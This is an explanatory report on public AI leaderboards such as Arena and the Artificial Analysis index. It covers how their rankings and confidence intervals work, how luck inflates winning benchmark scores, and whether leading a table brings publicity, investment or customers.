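# Public AI leaderboards as a pressure to release models quickly

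## What public AI leaderboards are

A public AI leaderboard is an online table that ranks AI models by votes or test scores. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta compete for first place. One worry is that this competition makes companies release new models sooner than they otherwise would, with less time to find their flaws.

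Some AI rankings come from websites that collect public votes, others from organisations that test other people's models, and others from developers that test their own models and publish the results at launch. Who can enter, how soon a new model appears, and which model ranks best all depend a good deal on the type of ranking.

### How a vote on Arena becomes a ranking

The largest crowd-voted leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and chooses the better one before the site reveals the models' names. The site draws a new pair of models for the next prompt. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, to all the votes and ranks the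 AI models by the resulting Arena scores. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

Visitors can also chat with a single model of their choice, and for a long time those chats did not affect the ranking. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of them into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles tended to prefer the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation had an advantage. Arena added a correction for each bias to its statistical model.

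A vote records which answer a user preferred, not necessarily which one was correct. But the questions come from real users. *Chatbot Arena*, the original paper on the site, lists live, fresh and diverse user questions among the things such a platform needs. In a later post, LMArena said that around 70% of each month's prompts were new, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the questions in advance, as it can with a fixed test that has leaked.

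Entry is fairly open. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to be publicly available, or about to be, and to have at least 1,000 votes. A model can be listed soon after its release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Arena added it to five of its tables the next day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the web development table on 5 September and the text table on 11 September. New models appear in battles more often, which shortens the wait. Developers can also gather votes before a launch by entering an unreleased model under a code name, which is called private testing.

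Arena began as a side project, which Zhang dates to 2023 in *LMArena*, a company profile published by Contrary Research. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, built the site with Ion Stoica, a professor there, and released the first leaderboard that May. By April 2025 the team had evaluated more than 400 models, and LMArena (2025) counted over 300 evaluations of models that had not yet been released. The founders formed a company that month and soon raised money from investors. The company now sells evaluations to customers that include the developers whose models it ranks.

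According to Zhang, the whole site had collected a little over 3 million comparisons by April 2025. On 22 November 2026, the text table alone had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models, according to Arena (2026). Old models stay on the list, and StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B, a small model from 2023, is in last place. Arena keeps separate tables for web development, images, video, search and other uses. Since June 2026 it has also ranked models on agent work, meaning longer tasks that a model carries out with tools. That ranking relies less on votes than on signals from the sessions, such as whether users download the resulting file or have to correct the model.

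### Tests that outside organisations run

A fixed test is closer to an exam, with the same tasks for every model and a marking scheme. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Academic researchers maintain the test and a public table of results, to which others can submit. Developers can also run the test themselves, and for years they featured their scores when they announced models. Published scores can therefore be independent or self-reported, and a reader who sees only a percentage in the news may not know which it is.

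Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and sells data about them, combines several tests into one number, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version with nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Some tests are small, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up a tenth of the index and has 66 command-line tasks that each model attempts three times. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions and gives separate credit for correct answers and for not making things up. In the knowledge-work test with the most weight, models produce reports and other files for simulated business projects, and AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the results. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to limit any favouritism towards a judge's own model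 family.

Artificial Analysis runs all of this itself, under the same conditions for every model, and developers mainly provide access. If they provide it early, the ranking can be ready on launch day, as it was for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic let the company test the model beforehand, and on 9 June Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had launched in first place with a score of 64.9, about 5 points ahead of the best model from any other developer. Artificial Analysis (2025) also sought AI labs as customers, advertising subscriptions for them and other businesses from $3,000 a quarter.

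Developers decide whether to grant early access, and their terms sometimes prevent testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a family of abstract reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, declined to run its verified evaluation on Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the foundation did not want its private questions to be subject to Anthropic's data retention requirement.

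The scale of a composite index also changes. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 but 50 on version 4.3, announced that September, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on the new version at 53. A developer can therefore lose first place when a rival releases a better model or when the index's operator changes what it measures.

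### Scores that developers publish themselves

Launch announcements are the fastest kind of ranking, since the scores come out with the model. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives three scores in its first paragraph: 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The next company to launch a model can't beat 99.9% by an amount worth announcing, so it has to find a different test to lead on.

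Usually there is also a table comparing the company's own model with its competitors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the successor it released in November 2026, reports that the new model scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when it can use tools. The next best figure in that row is 67.7%. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, the lead is much smaller, at 73.4% against 72.5%. According to the notes under the table, each company's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, come from a different set of tasks, so the figures in that row are not directly comparable.

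The numbers in a launch table may be accurate, but the developer chooses the tests, the rival models and the settings, and can leave out unfavourable results. A launch table is therefore unlikely to show the new model in third place on most rows. These tables are an odd case for the question of release pressure, because a company can nearly always arrange to come first in its own.

### The tables in late November 2026

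These were the first ten places on Arena's text table on 22 November 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much effort a model puts into an answer.

| Place | Model | Developer | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 |
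| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 |

Gemini 4 Carbon had entered the table at the top only a week earlier, according to the 9 to 15 November edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家. The strangest result is probably Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth place. Anthropic calls it its most capable generally available model, but it ranks just below Claude Opus 4.6, a much older Anthropic model.

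Other tables from the same weeks look different. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 took the first three places, with Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra entered that index on 17 November as the second-best model, but OpenAI had no models in the top fifteen on Arena's text table. GPT-6.2 Astra may not have collected enough votes there yet, but GPT-6 Astra had been on the table since September.

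Rankings also differ between Arena's own tables. The following week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for web development and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth. Claude Fable 5.2 also led on agent work, scoring 27.44% against 19.12% for the runner-up.

The tables probably disagree because they measure different things. Arena presents its text table as a ranking for everyday chat, where many models can now write a good email and votes may depend on tone or layout. Coding and science make up half of the Artificial Analysis index. So in the same week Google and Anthropic could both truthfully advertise the best model in the world, each citing a reputable table. It's unclear how this affects the pressure on a company. Losing first place in one table hurts less if the company can lead another, but there are also more tables in which it can fall behind.

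That week, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 seventh on the text table with 1,503 points, while Arena's page listed it eighth with 1,502. A one-point difference changed the model's rank by one place, although the margin of error on its score was 9 points in either direction.

### The claim that rankings speed up releases

The argument that public leaderboards make companies release models sooner than they otherwise would rests on three claims. The first is that leaderboards make small gaps between models visible as differences in rank. The second is that first place brings attention, customers or investment. The third is that a company can get these rewards only by releasing a model.

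Any of these steps could be false. Readers might learn to treat a gap of a few points as a tie, or to discount one leaderboard when another has a different winner. First place might matter little if customers choose by price or by trying the models on their own work. A company might get most of the attention by publishing impressive scores for a model it hasn't released. Even if the other three steps hold, the last does not necessarily follow, because a company that badly wants to be first could just as well hold a model back for another month until it is good enough to win.

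In the post about its work with developers, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed "how models are trained, which ones get released". This is some evidence that the votes affect releases, since Arena's operators talk to the developers, though their business also depends on the rankings being important. It doesn't show that the votes make companies release models sooner, because a company could use them to choose between two versions of a model without changing the launch date.

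AI companies would hurry to release models even without public leaderboards, because they compete for customers and very large amounts of capital. If Google releases a model a week after Anthropic does, ordinary commercial rivalry could explain the timing just as well as leaderboard pressure. Showing that leaderboards matter would require evidence that companies behave differently because of the rankings themselves.

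## How rankings magnify small differences between models

A ranking shows the order of models' scores but not the gaps between them. The second-place model may trail the first by one point or by two hundred. Whether the ranking exaggerates the difference between two models depends on the size of the gap. For Arena scores, the Bradley-Terry model converts that gap into the share of votes each model is expected to win against the other.

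### What a gap between two scores predicts

For two AI models, A and B, the prediction is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B)/400))

When two models have equal scores, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%. The 400 and the base of 10 are conventions from chess ratings. The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

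Arena once used Elo, the chess rating system. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains that Elo's settings determine how far a single win or loss moves a rating. The Bradley-Terry model instead fits all the scores together to find the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. This lets it use indirect evidence. If A wins 60% of its battles with C, and B wins 55% of its own with C, the fitted scores predict that A will beat B about 55% of the time, even if A and B have never been compared directly.

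The table below uses IT之家's figures for 16 to 22 November 2026, which include margins of error and vote counts. The last column applies the formula to each model's distance from first place.

| Place | Model | Arena score | Votes | Predicted share of votes for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
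| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ±4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1,488 ±4 | 44,364 | 55.6% |

So the best model on the table should win about 510 of every 1,000 battles against the second-best, and 534 against the seventh. One person would struggle to notice differences this small. Someone who compared Gemini 4 Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon on 100 prompts would find Carbon ahead in the final count only about 54% of the time.

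Google made both of those models, so the gap that matters for competition between companies is the 16 points between Gemini 4 Carbon and Meta's Muse Wonder. The gap between companies was smaller in the first week of September, when IT之家 listed Anthropic models in the first four places and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in fifth, 8 points behind the leader. Under the formula, the leader would be expected to win 51.2% of votes against Muse Spark 1.2.

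Scores are close together, so a small gain can raise a model's rank by many places. In Arena's text table from mid-November, the model in 10th place had 1,497 points and the model in 20th had 1,487. A new version of the 20th-place model that gained ten points would climb about ten places, but it would beat the old version in only 51.4% of battles.

Many voters see no difference between the two answers. Arena also publishes a ranking that leaves out tied votes, in which the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes. The gap between first and seventh place is 30 points in that ranking, compared with 24 in the mid-November table. This raises the first-place model's predicted share of votes against the seventh from 53.4% to 54.3%, so ties hide only a little of the difference between models.

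### How many votes it takes to confirm a lead

Two equally good models would each win half of their battles against each other in the long run, but a limited number of votes will rarely split evenly. With n votes, the standard error of a model's share is about 0.5/√n. Statisticians commonly treat a difference from half as more than chance only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.

A 7-point lead predicts a 51.007% share of direct votes, which is 1.007 percentage points above an even split. Setting 1.96 × 0.5/√n equal to 0.01007 shows that distinguishing this share from 50% at the 95% confidence level takes about 9,500 direct votes. A sample of that size would still miss the difference about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes around 19,000 votes. The gap between first and seventh place needs only about 800 votes for the same roughly even chance of detection.

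Arena had far fewer than 9,500 direct votes between its top two models, because Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,262 votes in total from battles with all its opponents. Indirect comparisons make up for some of the shortfall, but they cannot remove the noise in Carbon's own results.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the published margins of error. Near an even match, one percentage point of votes corresponds to about 7 points of Arena score. With 4,262 votes, the share is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way, or 10 Arena points, which matches the margin in the table. Halving a margin takes four times as many votes, so at 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, the margin would be about 22 points, nearly the whole distance between first and seventh place.

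### Confidence intervals and ties

The number after the ± sign gives a 95% confidence interval. If Arena repeatedly collected votes from the same kinds of users, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the score that unlimited votes would produce. LMArena released the code that calculates these intervals, which also reweights the data to treat models with fewer battles fairly. This matters because, according to the University of Michigan's article, Bradley-Terry rankings are reliable when models have similar numbers of comparisons, but otherwise a newer model can look stronger than it is.

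Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 1,515 to 1,525. The two overlap between 1,517 and 1,525, so the votes do not establish which model is better. The interval for Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh place, ends at 1,512, below the bottom of Carbon's, so Carbon's lead over it is probably real, though small.

Arena used to give such ties the same rank. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,451 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 1,446, both in first place. On 14 November 2025, Arena (2025) announced a different method. Every model now gets its own rank, which follows the order of the scores however close they are. A second column, the rank spread, gives the range of places the model could hold. Arena defines the two ends of the range as follows:

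- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

No model's interval lies wholly above Gemini 4 Carbon's, so Carbon's best possible rank is 1. Two models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon, have intervals that reach above 1,517, so Carbon's worst possible rank is 3. Claude Fable 5.2 could be as high as third. The range of possible ranks gets much wider further down the table. In the mid-November table, one of Moonshot's models was in 24th place with 3,995 votes and could have belonged anywhere from ninth to 50th.

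The new column gives careful readers more information than the old shared ranks did, but the change also gives different ranks to models that would previously have tied. In October 2025, both Google and Anthropic could truthfully advertise a model in first place. Under the present method, the same scores would put Google first and Anthropic second.

Arena's definition of a tie is also a little odd, because it counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the mid-November table, first place had a spread of 1 to 3 and eighth place a spread of 3 to 14, so they counted as tied even though the bottom of the first model's score interval was 11 points above the top of the eighth's. Two models can also differ measurably when their score intervals overlap. The intervals of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon do, but a direct test of the 14-point difference would just about separate them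 if the two errors are independent. For close pairs, testing the difference is better than looking for overlap.

More votes will keep shrinking these intervals. In May 2026, Arena said the votes it had begun to count from converted single-model chats would narrow the intervals and stabilise ranks faster. But the new votes also came from longer and harder prompts, so they changed what the ranking measured as well as how precisely it measured it.

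### Luck in the winning score

A fixed test has a limited number of tasks, and a model can be lucky in which tasks are included. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this luck affects the top of a leaderboard. Each model's score is a fair estimate on its own, but the first-place model got there partly through ability and partly through luck, so its score will be too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

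A simulation of two models shows how much a winning score can overstate a model's true success rate. One model's true success rate is 50.0%, the other's is 50.5%, and both attempt 500 tasks. Over 3,000 simulated tests, the winning score averaged 51.5%, while the winners' true success rate averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. When the true gap was 10 percentage points, the inflation almost disappeared, because luck hardly ever changed the winner. The inflation is therefore worst when many models are close together, and Xu and colleagues note that the gaps at the top have narrowed.

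Their correction estimates the inflation from the test's own results. It works like this for a test with N tasks:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, allowing repeats, where m is smaller than N. The default is N to the power 0.9, which for 500 tasks is 268.
2. Score all the models on the drawn tasks and rank them again.
3. For each place in the new ranking, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the drawn tasks. For first place, the result is usually positive.
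4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences for each place.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a small sample is noisier than the full test and so exaggerates the inflation.
6. Subtract the result from the published score at that place.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap, and the standard version draws as many tasks as the test contains. That works badly when models are nearly tied, because part of the gap between them on the full test is luck, and a full-sized resample gives that gap too much weight. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger than such gaps, so close models swap ranks in the resamples about as often as they would on a new test.

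The same resamples also give each model a rank interval, which by default covers at least 80% of its simulated ranks. The method then goes down the leaderboard, adding models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank.

Xu and colleagues applied this method to 173 entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 27 February 2026. Each entry is an AI model together with the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples. The third-place entry, which had solved 394 of the 500 tasks, two fewer than the leaders, came first in 26.4%. Each leader had a rank interval of 1 to 6, and the top tier contained 13 entries.

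Both leaders ran on the same AI model, Claude 4.5 Opus. Another entry in the top seven used that model with different software and scored 76.8%. The surrounding software may account for a difference of 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps between first and second place.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points, or four tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflates the leading score by 0.9 points, so a typical new record was about as large as the luck in a winning score. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven records could still be real improvements, because the estimate is for the leaders of February 2026, and an earlier record holder's score was probably inflated too, so some of the inflation cancels out when a new entry is compared with an old one. Xu and colleagues advise developers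 to claim a record only when their lead is larger than the inflation from luck.

They ran the same analysis on 14 tests from five families, covering software, customer service, instruction following and the quality of written answers. These are seven of them, with scores in percent:

| Test | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
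| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 43.43 | 4 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The correction to the top score exceeded one percentage point on 7 of the 14 tests, and on 12 of them the top tier held more than one model. The two largest corrections, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from small tests with 50 tasks each. Halving the inflation in the top score takes about four times as many tasks.

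The method performed well in two checks. In the first, Xu and colleagues randomly split each test in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In the second, they simulated tests that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores. The correction reduced the inflation in the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

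Some of the results, especially the size of the top tier, depend on choices within the method. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24 when the rank intervals cover 95% of the placings instead of 80%. The correction can also be too strong when one model really is well ahead. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for the variation a model would show if it took the same test twice, or for the gains a developer can make by submitting several variants and publishing the best.

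### What readers lose without the intervals

Readers of a plain ranking can't tell a tie from a lead, and news coverage tends to focus on the ranks. IT之家's November summary includes a note that models within the margin of error count as tied, but its headline announced that Gemini 4 Neon had entered the text table in third place, and the article said it had displaced Meta's Muse Wonder. Gemini 4 Neon led by 2 points, which by the rating formula means it would win 503 of 1,000 battles between them. Confirming that lead would take about 116,000 direct votes, and no ordinary Meta customer could have noticed the difference by using the two models. Rankings therefore add to ordinary commercial rivalry by creating losses, such as Meta's loss of third place, that exist only on the leaderboard.

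On the page for its text table, Arena introduces the leading model with its score and the phrase "7 points above rank 2". On the page for software and IT prompts, it gives the lead as one point. Neither lead is stated with a margin of error, although the scoring method also calculates one.

Readers who see only a model's rank, without intervals, also can't tell whether its score is settled or provisional. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the web development table in first place in early September, with a score of 1,797 ±24 from 1,199 votes. By late November it had 9,391 votes and a score of 1,764 ±8, below the bottom of its first interval. The winner's curse would lead us to expect such a fall, since a new model with few votes is more likely to reach first place if its early votes were lucky. Luck may not explain the whole fall, though, since Kimi K3's score on the same table also fell by 15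 points over those weeks, while Qwen 3.8 Max's didn't change.

### Whether a small average hides large gaps

A defender of rankings could reply that small gaps in the overall table understate the differences between models. Most prompts are easy, and two good models will do equally well on them. Suppose two models are evenly matched on 90% of prompts, but one wins 60% of the votes on the hard remainder. Its overall share is then 51%, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's predicted share against Gemini 4 Argon. That small lead would matter a lot to a customer with hard problems.

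Arena's category tables allow a rough test. If the reply is right, the gaps should be wider where the prompts are harder. These are the gaps between first and seventh place in several tables from November 2026, though the models in those places differ from table to table.

| Table | First place | Seventh place | Gap | Predicted share for first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all prompts | 1,527 ±10 | 1,503 ±9 | 24 | 53.4% |
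| Text, software and IT | 1,549 | 1,537 | 12 | 51.7% |
| Text, hard prompts | 1,544 ±19 | 1,528 ±6 | 16 | 52.3% |
| Text, multi-turn conversations | 1,564 ±25 | 1,514 ±7 | 50 | 57.1% |
| Web development | 1,824 ±16 | 1,764 ±8 | 60 | 58.5% |

The results on hard prompts don't support the reply, because the gap between the models is smaller there than overall, and Arena gives the leader a rank spread of 1 to 13. But the leader had only 1,022 votes in that category, too few to rule out a larger gap. Voters may also be worse at judging answers to hard prompts, since people who need help with a hard problem often can't tell which answer is correct. In that case, the models could differ a lot on hard tasks even if the votes are close.

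The reply fits conversations with several turns better. Arena's table shows a 50-point gap for them, twice the overall gap. But the leader's score there comes from 605 votes, so the true gap could be about as small as the overall one.

The clearest support comes from web development, where voters compare working pages and the gaps between models are well outside the margins of error. The gaps were larger in early September, when the first-place model led the third by 109 points and would be expected to win 65% of the votes between them. In the same week, the leader on the text table was 2 points ahead of second place, and the top two models on the coding table had the same score.

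Leading models differ widely, at least on some kinds of work, but the overall text ranking is a poor guide to these differences. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 24 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the text table and 55 points behind it on web development. A customer who used the overall text ranking to choose a model for building websites would have passed over the best one for the job because it was in seventh place.

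## What first place is worth and how long it lasts

A lead of 7 Arena points makes almost no difference to users, so a company would hurry to gain it only if first place itself brings a reward, such as publicity, investment, customers or job applicants. A good new model can bring all of these without any leaderboard, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where a model's rank changed without the model changing, or where a model did well without being first.

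### Publicity

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. The second sentence of the announcement says the model ranks first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as Pearl (2026) points out in the Gizmodo article *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. Google could cite the rank in the announcement because Artificial Analysis had tested the model before its release. The rank is more credible than a row in Google's own launch table because Artificial Analysis did the testing.

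A model can also make headlines from third place. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it ranked third on the same index. An open-weight model from China so close to the frontier was news whatever its exact rank. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published the same day, warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how well it does real work.

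Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a better test of what the ranking adds. It entered the index in fourth place in October, and Pearl calls its success "a minor earthquake in the AI world". About a week later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with version 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to ninth even though Moonshot had not changed the model. Gizmodo called the drop a major blow in its headline.

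Version 5 dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three others. The two new tests make up 30% of the index. FrontierCode 2.0 grades coding work on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now carry 60% of the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model was 12 points, up from 3 on the old version.

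Moonshot may have lost ground because developers can't train on private questions. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks Chinese developers have given mathematics and science a low priority. Under either explanation, the revision revealed something about the model, so the bad press wasn't purely a response to its ninth-place rank. But Gizmodo reported in its subheading that Kimi K3.1 Pro was no longer the fourth-best AI model in the world, and a publication can't run that kind of story without a leaderboard.

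The rankings also have a large audience outside the technology press. Arena (2026) claims more than 10 million monthly users, and MUFG, a large bank, reprints Arena's table for its clients in *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). The reprint shows that the bank expected its clients to be interested, but not that any of them moved money because of a rank.

### Investors

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares what happened to share prices around two Chinese launches, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, used market commentary to pick a window of a few days for each launch. He then measured how far each price moved between the close on the first day and the close on the last. These are some of the results:

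| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The broad market fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies took the losses. In 2025 the biggest losers were companies that supply computing power. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), compared with $60 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. If frontier models were that cheap to make and run, the industry might need fewer chips. The timing also suggests that investors were reacting to cost rather than benchmark scores. DeepSeek published R1's scores with the model on 20 January, but share prices moved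 mainly from the 24th, after analyses and adoption figures had circulated.

Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, and running the whole Artificial Analysis index on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so its release brought no similar news about costs. This time, two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, had the heaviest losses.

Zhipu and MiniMax shares both fell sharply, but only Zhipu had lost a top rank, when Kimi K3 overtook its GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index. Rank could therefore explain Zhipu's fall but not MiniMax's. Taboga's explanation covers both companies. They sell models close to the frontier and have little other business, so another good supplier hurts them directly. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have large businesses elsewhere and lost little. An effect of rank is also hard to find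 in the American figures, since futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0% even though the companies kept first and second place.

These comparisons are rough because Taboga did not adjust the returns for other news, and both windows fell in an earnings season. The second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He treats the figures as descriptive, and concludes that investors should focus on factors such as distribution, computing capacity and customer relationships rather than leaderboard ranks, which change every few weeks. He also concedes that "benchmarks are what markets observe". Investors can't measure a model's ability directly, so they may learn about it from a leaderboard even if the rank itself isn't what they are pricing.

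The October revision of the index would make a cleaner test because it changed ranks without any new product, but Taboga's paper is dated four days before it. Private investors don't seem to have required Moonshot to rank first, since the company was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion in the days after Kimi K3 came third.

### Customers and recruits

Moonshot also paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Taboga. Evidently, either third place was enough to attract more customers than Moonshot could serve, or the rank had little to do with demand.

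The best argument that first place wins customers comes from the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026) estimates that AI models keep between high single digits and 40% of their users after five months, while business software keeps about 90%. He writes that startups build on "whichever model wins this month" and switch the next. If he is right, a large group of customers is open to switching every month, and a new leader could win many of them.

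But customers who switch models may be looking for a lower price, so high turnover doesn't show that they follow the rankings. Taboga gives the example of Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. In a later post, Tunguz (2026) himself reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, go to models that are not state of the art. Banks and hospitals also need guarantees about data handling and legal liability, which a rank can't provide.

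For nearly three weeks, Claude Fable 5's first place could bring Anthropic publicity but no sales of the model. Anthropic had to suspend it three days after launch because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) nevertheless counts it as the leader for the whole period from 9 June to mid-July.

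First place could help with hiring too, since many researchers want to work on the best models. This would be hard to separate from the effects of pay, computing power and the reputation of future colleagues. Experienced researchers also have better ways to judge a laboratory than its Arena rank.

### Bets on first place

Two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, let people bet on which model or company will lead Arena's text table on a given date. Under its contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi checks the table at 10 a.m. Eastern Time. Each contract names one model and pays $1 if that model is first. Models can share a rank, so Kalshi breaks ties by Arena score, number of votes and earlier release date.

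Polymarket names companies in its contracts and checks the table at noon. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* decide the winner by rank, breaking ties first by unrounded Arena score and then by alphabetical order of company name. Both markets use the table without style control, Arena's statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers. On either market, a bettor's whole stake can depend on a difference in score that there are too few votes to confirm.

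DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results and volumes of the monthly markets. They are grouped here by winner:

| Month-end checks | Winning company on Polymarket | Winning model on Kalshi | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $15.1 million |
| November 2025–January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $72.8 million |
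| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $94.0 million |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed | $8.2 million |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $3.3 million |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed | $4.2 million |
| October 2026 | Google | None of those listed | $4.2 million |

Polymarket's trading volume over the 15 months was about $202 million and Kalshi's was about $12 million, though the two count volume differently. Polymarket's monthly volume fell from a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025 to less than an eighth of that in October 2026.

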